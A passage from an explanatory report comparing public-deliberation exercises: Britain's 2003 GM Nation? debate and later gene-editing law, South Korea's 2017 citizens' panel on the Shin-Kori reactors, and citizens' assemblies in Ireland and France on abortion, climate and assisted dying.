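Many scientists and officials thought that people opposed GM crops because they did not understand them, and that better education would change their minds. Sociologists call this view the deficit model. It had some basis, as surveys of the time found that many Europeans thought ordinary tomatoes contained no genes. But learning genetics would not answer questions about who would profit from a crop, who would pay if something went wrong, or why the soya had no label.

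By 2003 distrust had gone further. That June the prime minister, Tony Blair, dismissed his environment minister, Michael Meacher, who then publicly questioned the safety of GM food. An essay in the New Statesman (2003) predicted that people would tend to believe the opposite of whatever the government now said about GM. This reaction did the most damage in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulation.

### How GM Nation? worked

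The government's advisory commission on agricultural biotechnology proposed a public debate in 2001. Ministers agreed to pay for it and let an independent steering board, led by the academic lawyer Malcolm Grant, run it. They pledged to consider the public's views alongside expert advice when deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). This was a weaker promise than the one South Korea's government made in 2017, when it agreed to follow the verdict of a random sample of citizens on two nuclear reactors. Two expert groups separately reviewed the science and the economics, and both reported in July 2003.

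The organisers began with small workshops, where they asked members of the public which questions about GM mattered to them. They used the answers to write the briefing material and a feedback form. The first of six large regional meetings took place on 3 June 2003. Councils, campaign groups and village societies then arranged hundreds of their own, and the events ended on 18 July. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, on paper or on the website.

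The Independent reports 675 public meetings and 36,557 forms. Coghlan, in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, adds 1,200 letters and puts attendance at 8,000 or more, an average of at least about twelve people a meeting. The figures are rough, and the Open University puts the number of local meetings between 400 and 700.

The steering board knew that open meetings would attract people with strong opinions, so it also recruited ten small groups from the general public, with fewer than a hundred members in all. Each group met to discuss GM, its members spent about two weeks looking into the subject for themselves, and then they met again.

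More than half of the people who returned a form never wanted farmers to grow GM crops in Britain, and more than four in five were unhappy about eating GM food. The recruited groups started out less certain and saw more potential benefits, particularly in medicine and for poor countries. After two weeks of reading and talking, they were more worried about the risks than before. The board concluded in its September report that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism* (2003) lists this among the main findings, along with general unease and little support for early commercial growing.

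This seriously challenged the deficit model, but the evidence was thin. The board had no control group, and ten groups are too few to draw strong conclusions from about a country. Participants also chose their own reading, during weeks when several newspapers were campaigning against GM food. Different articles might have moved them the other way.

The board's findings on trust are more convincing, because the same complaint came up throughout. It reported "widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies", and many participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the report on the fear that the debate was "only a camouflage". The suspicion was reasonable, since Friends of the Earth was saying that several key ministers favoured commercial growing, according to material that the campaign site GMWatch (2003) reposted.

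A House of Commons committee also examined the exercise. Curry, in *Conduct of the GM public debate*, called it innovative, but his committee thought the government had given the organisers too little time and money. Participants also lacked important evidence from a three-year study comparing wildlife in fields of GM and ordinary crops across Britain. Researchers did not publish the results until October, three months after the last meeting.

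### What the open meetings missed

The biotechnology companies immediately attacked the result. Their trade body, the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, objected that "public meetings do not equal public opinion". It also said a statistical analysis had shown that campaign groups orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, a charge that Grant rejected, the journalist McCarthy reported. The analysis looked for clusters of forms with similar answers, but people who share an opinion tend to answer alike without being organised. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of orchestration, though the council was right about public meetings.

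Tom Horlick-Jones of Cardiff University led the independent evaluation of the debate, with Nick Pidgeon and other researchers from Cardiff, the University of East Anglia and the Institute of Food Research. They studied the debate for twelve months, with access to its behind-the-scenes planning. In February 2004 they reported that it was an important experiment but had not fulfilled its potential and had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling in Britain, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

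They could say this because they had commissioned a survey of their own. Interviewers from the polling company MORI questioned 1,363 people aged 15 and over in their homes between 19 July and 12 September 2003, after the public meetings had ended but before the steering board reported. They used quotas to make the sample match the population. In this sample, 36% opposed GM food. Ipsos' *GM Food* gives further results:

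| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People know too little about how GM food might affect health in the long run | 85% |
| Organisations separate from government are needed to regulate GM food | 79% |
| GM crops could benefit people in developing countries | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment | 44% |

Since 85% and 56% add up to 141%, at least 41% of the sample must have agreed both that GM crops could help poor countries and that nobody knew enough about their effects on health. A person with those two opinions has no obvious side to join at a public meeting, and little reason to attend one.

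As an invented example, suppose 36% of a population oppose GM food, 14% support it and 50% are undecided, and that opponents and supporters are each ten times as likely as the undecided to return a form. Opponents will then send about 65% of the forms, supporters 25% and the undecided 9%. The public will look sharply divided, though half of it has no settled opinion. If only opponents are ten times as likely to reply, they will send 85% of the forms, and the public will look almost united against GM food. Collecting more forms would not help in either case. The 1,363 interviews were better evidence of national opinion than the 36,557 forms because the error comes from who replies.

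Survey respondents shared the meeting participants' worries about health and wanted regulators who were independent of the government. But the open meetings overrepresented people who had already decided against GM.

One possible defence of the steering board is that the survey respondents had not studied the subject. If learning hardens people's attitudes, a better-informed public might have held views closer to those of people at the open meetings. The recruited groups moved in that direction, but this does not show that an informed public would have become as opposed as the people at the meetings. Most of those people had also not started undecided and become opposed by learning about the subject. A deliberative poll with a control group could have tested the idea properly.

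The debate's official aim, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), included informing the government about the "nature and spectrum of the public's views". Open meetings can do part of this by revealing what people object to and why, but they cannot show how many people hold each view. Horlick-Jones and colleagues later wrote that the evaluators considered the debate a success in generating wide interest and thoughtful discussion.

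### The maize decision

The wildlife trials covered three crops modified to survive a particular weedkiller, so that farmers could spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. GM beet and oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds and weed seeds than ordinary fields, and so less food for insects and birds. GM maize fields had more, partly because farmers sprayed ordinary maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban.

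On 9 March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced the government's decision, which followed the trial results for each crop. She opposed commercial growing of the beet and the oilseed rape. She agreed in principle to the maize, a variety called Chardon LL that belonged to the German company Bayer, on condition that farmers grew it as they had in the trials and that the industry paid compensation to any farmers whose crops the maize contaminated. Three weeks later Bayer withdrew the maize, saying the conditions would make it uneconomic. No farmer has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since.

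The debate's influence on these decisions is hard to find. Ministers would probably have made the same choice about all three crops from the trial results alone, and approving the maize went against the board's finding of little support for early commercial growing. The conditions might owe something to the debate, since participants had asked for firm regulation. Bayer had a further reason to give up, because the supermarkets had made clear years earlier that they did not want GM ingredients. Dairy farmers could have fed the maize to their cows, but they sold their milk to those supermarkets.

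### Gene editing and the law in 2026

Gene editing led to the next change in policy. Tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving behind a gene from another species. The resulting plant can be identical to one that ordinary breeding might have produced. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants still counted as GM organisms under European law. Britain left the EU in 2020, which allowed it to write different rules.

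Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023. An organism is "precision bred" if every change that biotechnology made to its genome is stable and could have resulted from traditional breeding. The regulations for plants took effect on 13 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Finalizes Precision Breeding Rules for Plants*. A company must still get confirmation that its plant qualifies, and a separate authorisation for food, but it avoids the risk assessments and labels that GM crops require. The regulations cover only England. Scotland has no plans for similar legislation, and Northern Ireland follows EU food rules, according to Murgitroyd's *A milestone for precision breeding*.

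The government had consulted the public on this in 2021, again by inviting anyone to respond. Most of the individuals who replied wanted to keep gene-edited plants under the GM rules, but ministers went ahead. GM Nation? had given them a good argument for discounting such a result. Self-selection therefore harmed the opponents too, because a minister can dismiss a hostile response much more easily when it comes from volunteers than when it comes from a representative sample.

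The campaign group Beyond GM went to court instead, with two organic farmers and a food journalist who complained that without compulsory labels they could not keep gene-edited ingredients out of their supply chains or their shopping. In June 2026 the High Court ruled for them in *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2026). Officials had wrongly told the farming minister, Daniel Zeichner, that he could require labels only on seeds, when the 2023 Act gave him wider powers. The judge held that this mistake made the decision irrational in law. He did not find that the plants were dangerous, and he rejected the claimants' arguments about human rights and protected habitats.

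Less than three weeks later a new farming minister, Stephen Morgan, decided to keep the policy of no compulsory labels. He had been in office for eleven days and had discussed it with officials for about fifteen minutes, according to court papers in GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*. GMWatch opposes the regulations, so its account is partisan, but it published both sides' documents. Beyond GM has since brought a second case. Case (2026) reported in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* that the court would consider in November whether to strike the regulations down.

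The EU has moved most of the way towards England's position. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law on "new genomic techniques", which Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) describe in *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU*. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced fall into category 1, and farmers will be able to grow them much like ordinary crops. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2 and stay under the GM rules. At the Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants*. England's definition has no such exception. All three crops in the British trials were weedkiller-tolerant, so a gene-edited version of Bayer's maize would face the full GM rules in the EU.

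England may not keep its own precision-breeding rules for long. In November 2026 Britain and the EU published an agreement under which Britain will follow EU food and farming rules, including those on GM organisms. England's rules will last until July 2028, when the EU law starts to apply, and companies can go on selling products under them until October 2029, as the biotechnologist Denis Murphy explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK-EU Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) agreement*. Critics of the agreement fear losing England's faster approvals, according to Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*. Opponents of gene editing also object to the EU law, and a coalition of plant breeders, farmers and food companies has challenged it in the EU's court, GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice* reports.

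### What changed the policy

New technology is the best explanation for the change in the rules. England and the EU reached similar definitions within three years of each other, although only England had held a debate like GM Nation? and left the EU. Both had to regulate gene editing, which made the old boundary hard to defend because a regulator might be unable to tell a gene-edited plant from a conventional one. Legislators did not need to settle the argument about moving genes between species, because they could leave those crops under the old rules and make a new category for the others. Expert committees on human genome editing similarly set enhancement aside and concentrated on disease.

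England moved first because of Brexit. According to the judgment, the minister wanted a "first mover competitive advantage" over the EU in attracting companies, and he went ahead although he knew of the harm to organic farmers.

Time probably helped, because the anger of 1999 had faded and a generation had grown up since BSE. But time alone did not bring back the crops that people argued about in 2003, which are still restricted, as GMWatch's *Review 606* acknowledges.

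GM Nation? had little effect on either change. In 2004 ministers acted on the results of the wildlife trials, and nothing in the 2023 Act depended on what people had said at the 2003 meetings. The debate did not bring the camps any closer either. The companies dismissed the result, the campaigners treated it as a mandate, and most of the public, who had doubts about both sides, had not taken part. Since the 2026 ruling, campaigners have renewed their calls for greater public involvement in decisions about genetic technology, according to The Ecologist.

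## South Korea's 2017 decision on two nuclear reactors

In 2017 South Korea's government asked several hundred citizens whether to finish two nuclear reactors that the president had promised to cancel. The organisers chose the participants by lot and polled them as they learned, whereas GM Nation? was open to anyone. A majority wanted to finish the reactors, and the government followed their advice.

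### From pledge to panel

In June 2016 the nuclear regulator approved Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors on the south-east coast near Ulsan. Koreans had been more worried about nuclear power since the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and in September 2016 earthquakes struck less than 50 km from the site. Moon Jae-in won the presidency in May 2017 after promising to stop the two reactors and phase out nuclear power. Kim and Bae (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation*, note that four of the five main candidates favoured a phase-out.

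By June the project was 29.5% complete and had cost about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. That month Moon said he would seek a "social consensus" instead of cancelling the project. The cabinet decided to suspend the work and set up a committee to run a public deliberation.

Neither side had asked for the exercise. *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and colleagues, 2019), a Hanyang University evaluation, found that the government had consulted neither camp and never explained who had proposed the idea. Anti-nuclear groups thought Moon was breaking his promise, and argued for weeks about whether to boycott before agreeing to take part. The reactor operator's union and residents near the site, who expected jobs and development money from the plant, protested the suspension.

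The committee could only advise. But on 31 July the prime minister promised that the government would fully accept the result.

### How the panel worked

Academic bodies nominated 29 people for the committee, and the government let both camps strike names they distrusted. It then chose eight of the remaining 17 and appointed a former judge, Kim Ji-hyung, as chair. The committee had no nuclear experts because its job was to run the deliberation, not to judge the reactors.

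Between 25 August and 9 September, interviewers phoned 20,006 people, and nearly 6,000 said they were willing to join the panel. The committee grouped these volunteers by sex, age and opinion of the reactors, then drew 500 at random in the same proportions as the public. Grouping by opinion kept committed people on either side from being overrepresented, as they had been at many GM Nation? meetings. The panel could still differ from the public in other ways, since an undecided person who volunteers for a month of study is probably more curious than one who declines.

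On 16 September, 478 people came to an orientation day. Over the next month they received a 70-page booklet and 11 video lectures, and could question experts from both sides. According to Participedia, each camp wrote its own chapter of the booklet, and the committee reversed the order of the two chapters in half the copies. From 13 to 15 October, 471 of the panelists met at a training centre in Cheonan, south of Seoul. Four sessions covered the general case, safety and the environment, the economics, and the final choice. In each, the panelists heard presentations from both camps, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and questioned the experts.

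### Who changed their minds

The committee polled the panel four times, counting the original phone survey, and asked for opinions on the reactors in three of those polls.

| Survey | Resume | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone survey, August–September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Arrival at the three-day meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| End of the meeting, with no "undecided" option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

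The final margin of 19 points was well outside the 3.6-point sampling error reported in VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

Support for resuming rose by 22.9 points, and support for stopping rose by 12.9 points. Together the gains equal 35.8 points, exactly the share of people who were undecided at first. The totals are therefore consistent with nobody switching sides and the undecided splitting 64 to 36 in favour of resuming.

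Other evidence suggests that most of the change came from undecided panelists, although the totals cannot rule out people switching sides, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, compared panelists' answers at the beginning and end of the three days. About 130 were undecided on arrival and about 13 at the end, and they attribute the growth in support for resuming to this group. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, reaches the same conclusion about the whole process. Jung (2017), in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*, reports that the chair told reporters many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views, but moving from "undecided" to "resume" would also count as a change.

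The balance between the two sides hardly changed. Among people who had an opinion, the share who wanted to resume construction was 57% in the August phone survey, 59% when the panel arrived in Cheonan, and 59.5% at the end.

The exercise is good evidence that study and discussion help undecided people reach a decision, but weak evidence that they move people between camps. It also showed that the undecided still leaned towards resuming construction after a month of hearing both sides, which an ordinary poll could not have shown.

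Even the first of these findings needs some caution, because the committee had no control group. For comparison, it could have polled again some of the people it had phoned but not invited. The change during the meeting is easier to attribute to the meeting, since the undecided fell from a quarter of the panel to 3% in three days. Some panelists may have picked a side because they felt that people asked to advise the country ought to have an answer.

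The format does not seem to inherently favour nuclear power. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean exercise with a deliberative poll that Japan held in 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, in which support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly.

### The second answer

The committee also asked what should happen to nuclear power in general. Of the panelists, 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the current level, and at most 11% wanted more. Since 40.5% had voted to stop the two reactors, at least 12.7% of the panel must have wanted both to finish them and to reduce the use of nuclear power. Isozaki's explanation is that panelists cared most about safety and wanted less nuclear power, but doubted that renewable energy could replace it immediately.

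Asking two questions gave each camp something. The industry got its reactors, and Moon could announce on 22 October that construction would resume but that his government would still build no others. He thanked the committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people" and asked those who had supported his pledge to accept its recommendation, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

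The campaign to stop the reactors accepted the result at once. The delegation in favor of resuming construction, 신고리 5,6호기 건설재개 측 대표단 (2017), promised to listen to its opponents.

The camps accepted the result without being persuaded by it, and they went on arguing for what they had wanted before. The pro-nuclear alliance 원자력살리기국민연대, in *신고리 5,6호기 공론화위 권고안 대환영* (2017), took the vote as encouragement to keep building reactors, although most of the panel wanted less nuclear power. The Dissolve's essay *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, by a supporter of the phase-out, called the decision "ridiculous" because the number of reactors would now rise.

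The second answer also had a weaker basis. The official order that created the committee mentioned only the two reactors, and the panel spent most of its time on them. Each side's video lectures covered five topics, only one of which was the future of energy policy.

### Criticisms and replies

The camps fought hardest over the booklet. The committee meant to hand it out at the orientation, but their arguments delayed it and it was posted on 28 September, so the panelists had nearly two weeks less to read it. About two-thirds said they read it from cover to cover. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that it had raised 19 objections to the other side's chapter, and that its opponents accepted two, put five in footnotes and ignored twelve. The society was judging its opponents' text, and its own side went on to win, but some misleading claims could have survived because experts had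 checked only the booklet's numbers and not its other arguments.

The reactors' opponents had a stronger case when they complained about the experts. All but a few of the ten speakers for resuming were academics or researchers, and the others worked for the operator. Only half of the twelve speakers for stopping were academics, and the rest were campaigners, party officials, an analyst and a local resident. A committee that audited the process called the failure to correct this imbalance a serious error. We cannot tell how much the imbalance mattered, because the panelists who already had opinions were leaning towards resuming before they met any of the experts.

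Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, argue that the last speech before the vote influenced the final survey. In that speech, a campaigner against the reactors described the suffering of local residents, a subject hardly anyone had raised until then. Panelists then wrote about residents far more than Kim and Yim had expected. The speech plausibly affected what people wrote, but some would have thought of the residents anyway when asked what the government should do next. If the speech also affected the vote, it helped the campaigners against the reactors, who lost.

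The panelists mostly complained that there was too little discussion. An hour is short for ten people, and each group spent much of it agreeing on one question for each side. In one round, members had less than two minutes each to speak, according to 주 and colleagues. One panelist told them that the meeting should have lasted four or five days.

The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) also criticises the lack of attention to people living near the plant. The camp that favoured resuming construction had asked for about 150 of them to be on the panel, but the committee refused because the panel was meant to represent the whole country. Many of the closest residents wanted the reactors, so including them would probably have widened the margin in favour of resuming.

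Other critics say the money already spent forced the panel to support resuming construction. The 1.6 trillion won should not have mattered in itself, because it was gone either way. But finishing the reactors would cost less than building the same capacity from scratch, so the timing did favour resuming, for a legitimate reason. A panel that met before construction began might have decided differently. Some pundits saw the opposite bias and thought that suspending the work put pressure on the panel to vote against the reactors. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the operator expected the pause to cost it 100 billion won ($88 million).

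The government may also have kept its promise to follow the Shin-Kori panel because doing so did not require writing anything off. Kim and Bae compare the case with a deliberation on the island of Jeju, where a panel opposed the opening of a for-profit hospital that was ready to receive patients. Following that panel would have meant writing off a finished building, and the governor gave the hospital a conditional licence even though he had said he would respect the result. The Shin-Kori case therefore doesn't show whether the Korean government would have followed a panel whose decision was expensive.

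A final criticism is that Moon used citizens to escape blame for breaking a promise. Campaigners told him that he could have made the decision himself, either way, and defended it. This is fair, and hard to rebut because the government was secretive about how it chose the format. In Moon's defence, he gave up control of the decision, and most observers had expected the panel to oppose finishing the reactors. The panel also gave a reason for finishing them that his opponents and many of his own voters could accept.

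### What lasted

Construction resumed within weeks. From 2018 the operator let groups of ordinary citizens inspect the work and propose improvements, according to the Asia Economy journalist Kim. Shin-Kori 5, now called Saeul 3, was operating by September 2026, according to *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (Patel, 2026). It was originally due in March 2021. The three-month pause accounts for little of the delay, and the builders also had to strengthen the reactor to meet newer safety rules. Shin-Kori 6, now Saeul 4, was due to follow.

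The panel's advice to shrink the industry remained government policy for about five years. Moon's government planned to close 11 ageing reactors by 2034. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, won the 2022 election after promising to make the country a leader in nuclear energy. In January 2023 the government's new electricity plan dropped all 11 closures and added two reactors that Moon had cancelled, as the anti-nuclear campaigner 이 (2024) describes in *기후위기 대응과 정부의 핵진흥 정책에 대한 제안*.

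Moon's party returned to power in 2025 and did not restore the phase-out. In June 2026 the operator chose a site for two more large reactors and another for a small one, according to World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026). Nam (2026) reports in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic* that the government was turning to nuclear power to supply a planned cluster of chip factories because demand for electricity was outpacing renewable energy. In October the regulator allowed Kori 3 and 4, two of the reactors that Moon had meant to close, to run for ten more years, and they should restart in 2027 (World Nuclear News' *Korea's Kori 3 and 4 set for restarts in 2027* (2026)).

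The panel's two answers fared differently partly because restarting construction took only one government decision, which became harder to reverse with each month of work. Shrinking the industry would have required successive governments to refuse new reactors and close old ones, and no later government had promised to follow the panel.

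## Citizens' assemblies and law in Ireland and France

South Korea's government followed its panel's advice on the two reactors within days. In Ireland and France, where citizens' assemblies considered abortion, climate change and assisted dying, the law could change only if parliament, and sometimes the whole electorate, agreed. Ireland adopted a new abortion law after its assembly, but polls suggest that most of the public had turned against the old law before the assembly voted, so the case is weaker evidence that assemblies improve policy than advocates often claim.

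### Ireland's abortion assembly

Abortion was already illegal in Ireland in 1983, when voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution. The amendment gave the unborn and the pregnant woman an equal right to life, so parliament could no longer legalise abortion by ordinary law. It passed with 66.9% of the vote after one of the most bitter campaigns in the country's history (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020, *The Death of Conservative Ireland?*). Politicians learned to avoid the subject. In 2013 a government led by the centre-right Fine Gael party proposed a law allowing abortion in very limited cases, and several of the party's members of parliament left to found a rival party.

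In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy, with 99 members drawn by lot to match the population in age, gender, social class and region. The assembly spent five weekends on the amendment between November 2016 and April 2017, heard 25 experts and reviewed 300 of the thousands of public submissions, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*.

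About 90 members voted by secret ballot on the final weekend. They voted 79 to 12 against keeping the amendment in full. 98FM's *Citizen's Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report* records that 56% then preferred to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and according to The Journal, 57% wanted the new wording to leave the whole matter to parliament. The vote to replace the amendment led to heated exchanges between members, and Laffoy admitted that it had been a "fraught" day.

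The last ballot asked which reasons should make an abortion lawful, and up to what stage of pregnancy. newDemocracy's *Citizens Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) describes how members had extended the organisers' draft list of eight reasons to 13 by Sunday morning. Overall, 64% said abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons. Newspapers led with that result, but members' votes on the full ballot were spread along a continuum, from a very small group who would never allow abortion to others who wanted no restrictions.

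A parliamentary committee then spent several months on the report and changed it. It wanted to delete the amendment without replacing it. It accepted abortion on request up to 12 weeks, partly because a law with an exception for rape would force women to prove that they had been raped. It rejected the assembly's advice to allow abortion for serious foetal abnormalities that are not fatal. The government went back to something close to the assembly's wording and asked voters to replace the amendment with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted in favour, almost exactly the share that had voted for the ban 35 years earlier.

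### Did the assembly change the vote?

Surveys best support the view that opinion had already moved. In March 2017, a month before the assembly voted, a newspaper poll found that only 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it stood, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. In the assembly, the figure was 13%.

The likely causes are much older than the assembly. Elkink and colleagues surveyed voters leaving polling stations in 2018 and found that church attendance and age best explained how people voted. Weekly mass attendance had fallen from 90% of Irish people in 1973 to 30% in their survey. It was 11% among voters under 30 and 81% among those aged 75 or over. Nobody under 53 in 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983.

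The 16% in the March poll shows that the old rule was unpopular, but not that people already wanted the new one, because someone who wanted an exception only for rape and someone who wanted abortion on request would both have rejected the amendment. The assembly may have helped make the 12-week proposal respectable.

Some evidence suggests that the assembly persuaded voters directly. In the same exit poll, people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes, and Elkink and colleagues conclude that Ireland's assemblies have had "a genuine impact on policy outcomes". Suiter (2018), in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums*, adds that people who felt they fully understood the issues were also more likely to vote Yes. But voters in an exit poll are questioned only once, after they have decided, so the poll can't show whether the assembly changed their minds. People who follow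 politics closely may be both more liberal and more likely to have heard of an assembly, and people who liked its conclusions had more reason to remember it. To decide the result, the assembly would also have had to turn about one voter in six from No to Yes, which is a lot to expect of a body most people knew only from the news.

We know even less about whether the members changed their minds, because they voted only at the end. Unlike the Korean committee, the organisers also did not recruit by opinion, so the 99 members may have been more liberal than the country from the start.

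The remaining explanation is that the assembly gave politicians cover. Suiter, who worked on the exit poll, thinks many of them may have first been attracted to it as a way to hand a contentious issue to somebody else. This fits the history well. By early 2017 few voters wanted to keep the amendment, but no government had put its removal to a vote, and the last one to take up the subject had lost members of parliament over it. After the assembly, the two big centre-right parties could let their members vote as they liked on a proposal that neither party had proposed itself. But the survey evidence is only indirect, because nobody seems to have systematically asked legislators what they would have done without an assembly.

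Political cover for the government and a shift in public opinion that was already under way explain most of what happened. The assembly probably led to an earlier referendum and a more liberal law than a nervous government would have managed alone. It could have had this effect on policy without anyone changing sides.

### Proposals that voters rejected

An assembly's backing doesn't guarantee that voters will approve a proposal. Ireland's earlier Constitutional Convention, which mixed citizens with politicians, recommended both same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidents. The government held referendums on both on the same day in May 2015. Voters approved same-sex marriage with 62% in favour and rejected the lower age limit with 73% against.

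The assembly on gender equality, which sat in 2020 and 2021, recommended, among other changes, extending the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage and replacing a passage about a woman's "life within the home" with a duty on the state to support care. On 8 March 2024 voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7% and the care amendment by 73.9%, although the government and the main opposition parties supported both.

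Defenders of assemblies can argue that voters never saw what the members had proposed on care. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the community. The government's wording required the state only to "strive" to support care within families, and some disability campaigners opposed it as an empty promise. This defence is weaker for the family amendment, because the government kept closer to the assembly's idea and voters still rejected the amendment by two to one.

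Elkink and colleagues suggested in 2020 that voters are more willing to accept change when an assembly comes before a referendum. The 2024 results are evidence against that as a general rule. The referendums that passed, on abortion and same-sex marriage, concerned issues on which opinion had been shifting for decades.

Ireland has kept holding assemblies, and may hold one on AI. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) describes the assembly on biodiversity loss that she chaired in 2022 and 2023. A parliamentary committee endorsed all of its recommendations, and the government endorsed all but ten. However, a government can easily say it supports a recommendation, and the French had already found that "support" can mean many things.

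### France's climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron announced a citizens' convention on climate in April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that had started over fuel taxes. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. Their task was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They produced 149 proposals.

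Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. The think tank Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020) notes that this promise covered only the most fully worked-out proposals, a qualification that most people forgot. When he met the members in June 2020, he rejected proposals for a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. Natura Sciences reports that he promised to pass on the other 146.

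Sources differ on how many of the proposals became law. Macron's figure of 146 counts the proposals he had not vetoed and meant to forward, whether or not parliament would pass them.

The government later kept a generous tally of the proposals it had partly or completely implemented. For example, the convention had asked for support for compostable packaging, and the government gave itself credit because its economic recovery plan would help develop recycling, with €80 million to help local councils deal with food and garden waste. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by Réseau Action Climat, a coalition of environmental campaign groups, lists this among 12 measures that the government counted as fully or partly done but that were missing from the budget bill for 2021. That test was strict, because a government can pay for something outside the main budget.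 In an analysis of 15 flagship measures, reproduced in Cdurable.info's *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020), the coalition accused ministers of delaying and weakening proposals that they had not openly refused.

In March 2021, the environmental news site Reporterre applied the strictest test, counting only proposals that the government had taken up unaltered, and found that about 10% qualified.

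Two proposals show why the totals differ so much. The convention wanted to make "ecocide", or severe damage to the environment, a crime, but the Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021 made it a lesser offence. The convention also wanted to end domestic flights wherever a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours, and the act ended them only where the train took less than two and a half. Both proposals count as adopted if the total covers every subject the law dealt with, and as refused if it covers only proposals that passed unaltered.

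At their last session, in early 2021, the members instead marked the government's response out of ten, and gave it 2.7 on ecocide. An official at the environment ministry replied that the government had openly disagreed with them on some measures. That is a fair defence of the ecocide decision, but it doesn't excuse breaking the "without filter" promise, which had ruled out such disagreement.

None of these counts measures climate impact well, because each gives a packaging subsidy the same weight as a constitutional amendment. They do show how an ambitious promise can do damage. If Macron had promised to answer each proposal with reasons, the same Climate Act might have looked like a respectable result. In *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*, Forteza (2021), then a member of parliament, put a citizen's question about the broken promise to the environment minister. The question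 lapsed a year later, when her term ended.

### The end-of-life convention

Macron made no such promise to the second convention. Between December 2022 and April 2023, 184 people chosen by lot considered whether French law on the end of life was adequate. Of those who voted, 76% wanted to allow some form of assisted dying, with conditions.

The law took three more years. The first bill lapsed when Macron dissolved the National Assembly, the lower house, in June 2024. In January 2025 the prime minister, François Bayrou, decided to split it into one bill on palliative care and another on assisted dying. The Senate rejected the assisted dying bill three times, and a joint committee of the two chambers failed to find a compromise. The National Assembly passed it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement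 une proposition de loi* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld the whole law on 14 August, with some reservations about how to apply it, and it appeared in the official gazette five days later, as RTL's *L'aide à mourir entre officiellement dans le droit français* (2026) reports. It should take effect in 2027, though Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, warns that much preparation remains.

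Under the law, an adult with a serious and incurable illness in an advanced phase can ask a doctor for help to die. The patient must be able to express a free and informed choice, and their suffering must be unrelieved by treatment or unbearable to them. The doctor consults a panel of professionals and gives a decision with reasons. The patient must then wait at least two days before confirming the request. Health workers can refuse to take part.

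Macron said that the Constitutional Council's decision completed "an exemplary democratic debate", according to RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026). The law went in the direction the convention favoured, but Macron had said during his 2022 election campaign, months before the convention met, that he favoured moving towards Belgium's law, which allows euthanasia. Polls had also long found large majorities for a change. The convention may still have made the bill easier to introduce.

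It did not reconcile the two sides in parliament. The National Assembly first passed the bill in May 2025 by 305 to 199, a margin of 106. By the last vote the margin had fallen to 50, and the Senate never came to support the bill.

### What reviews of many cases found

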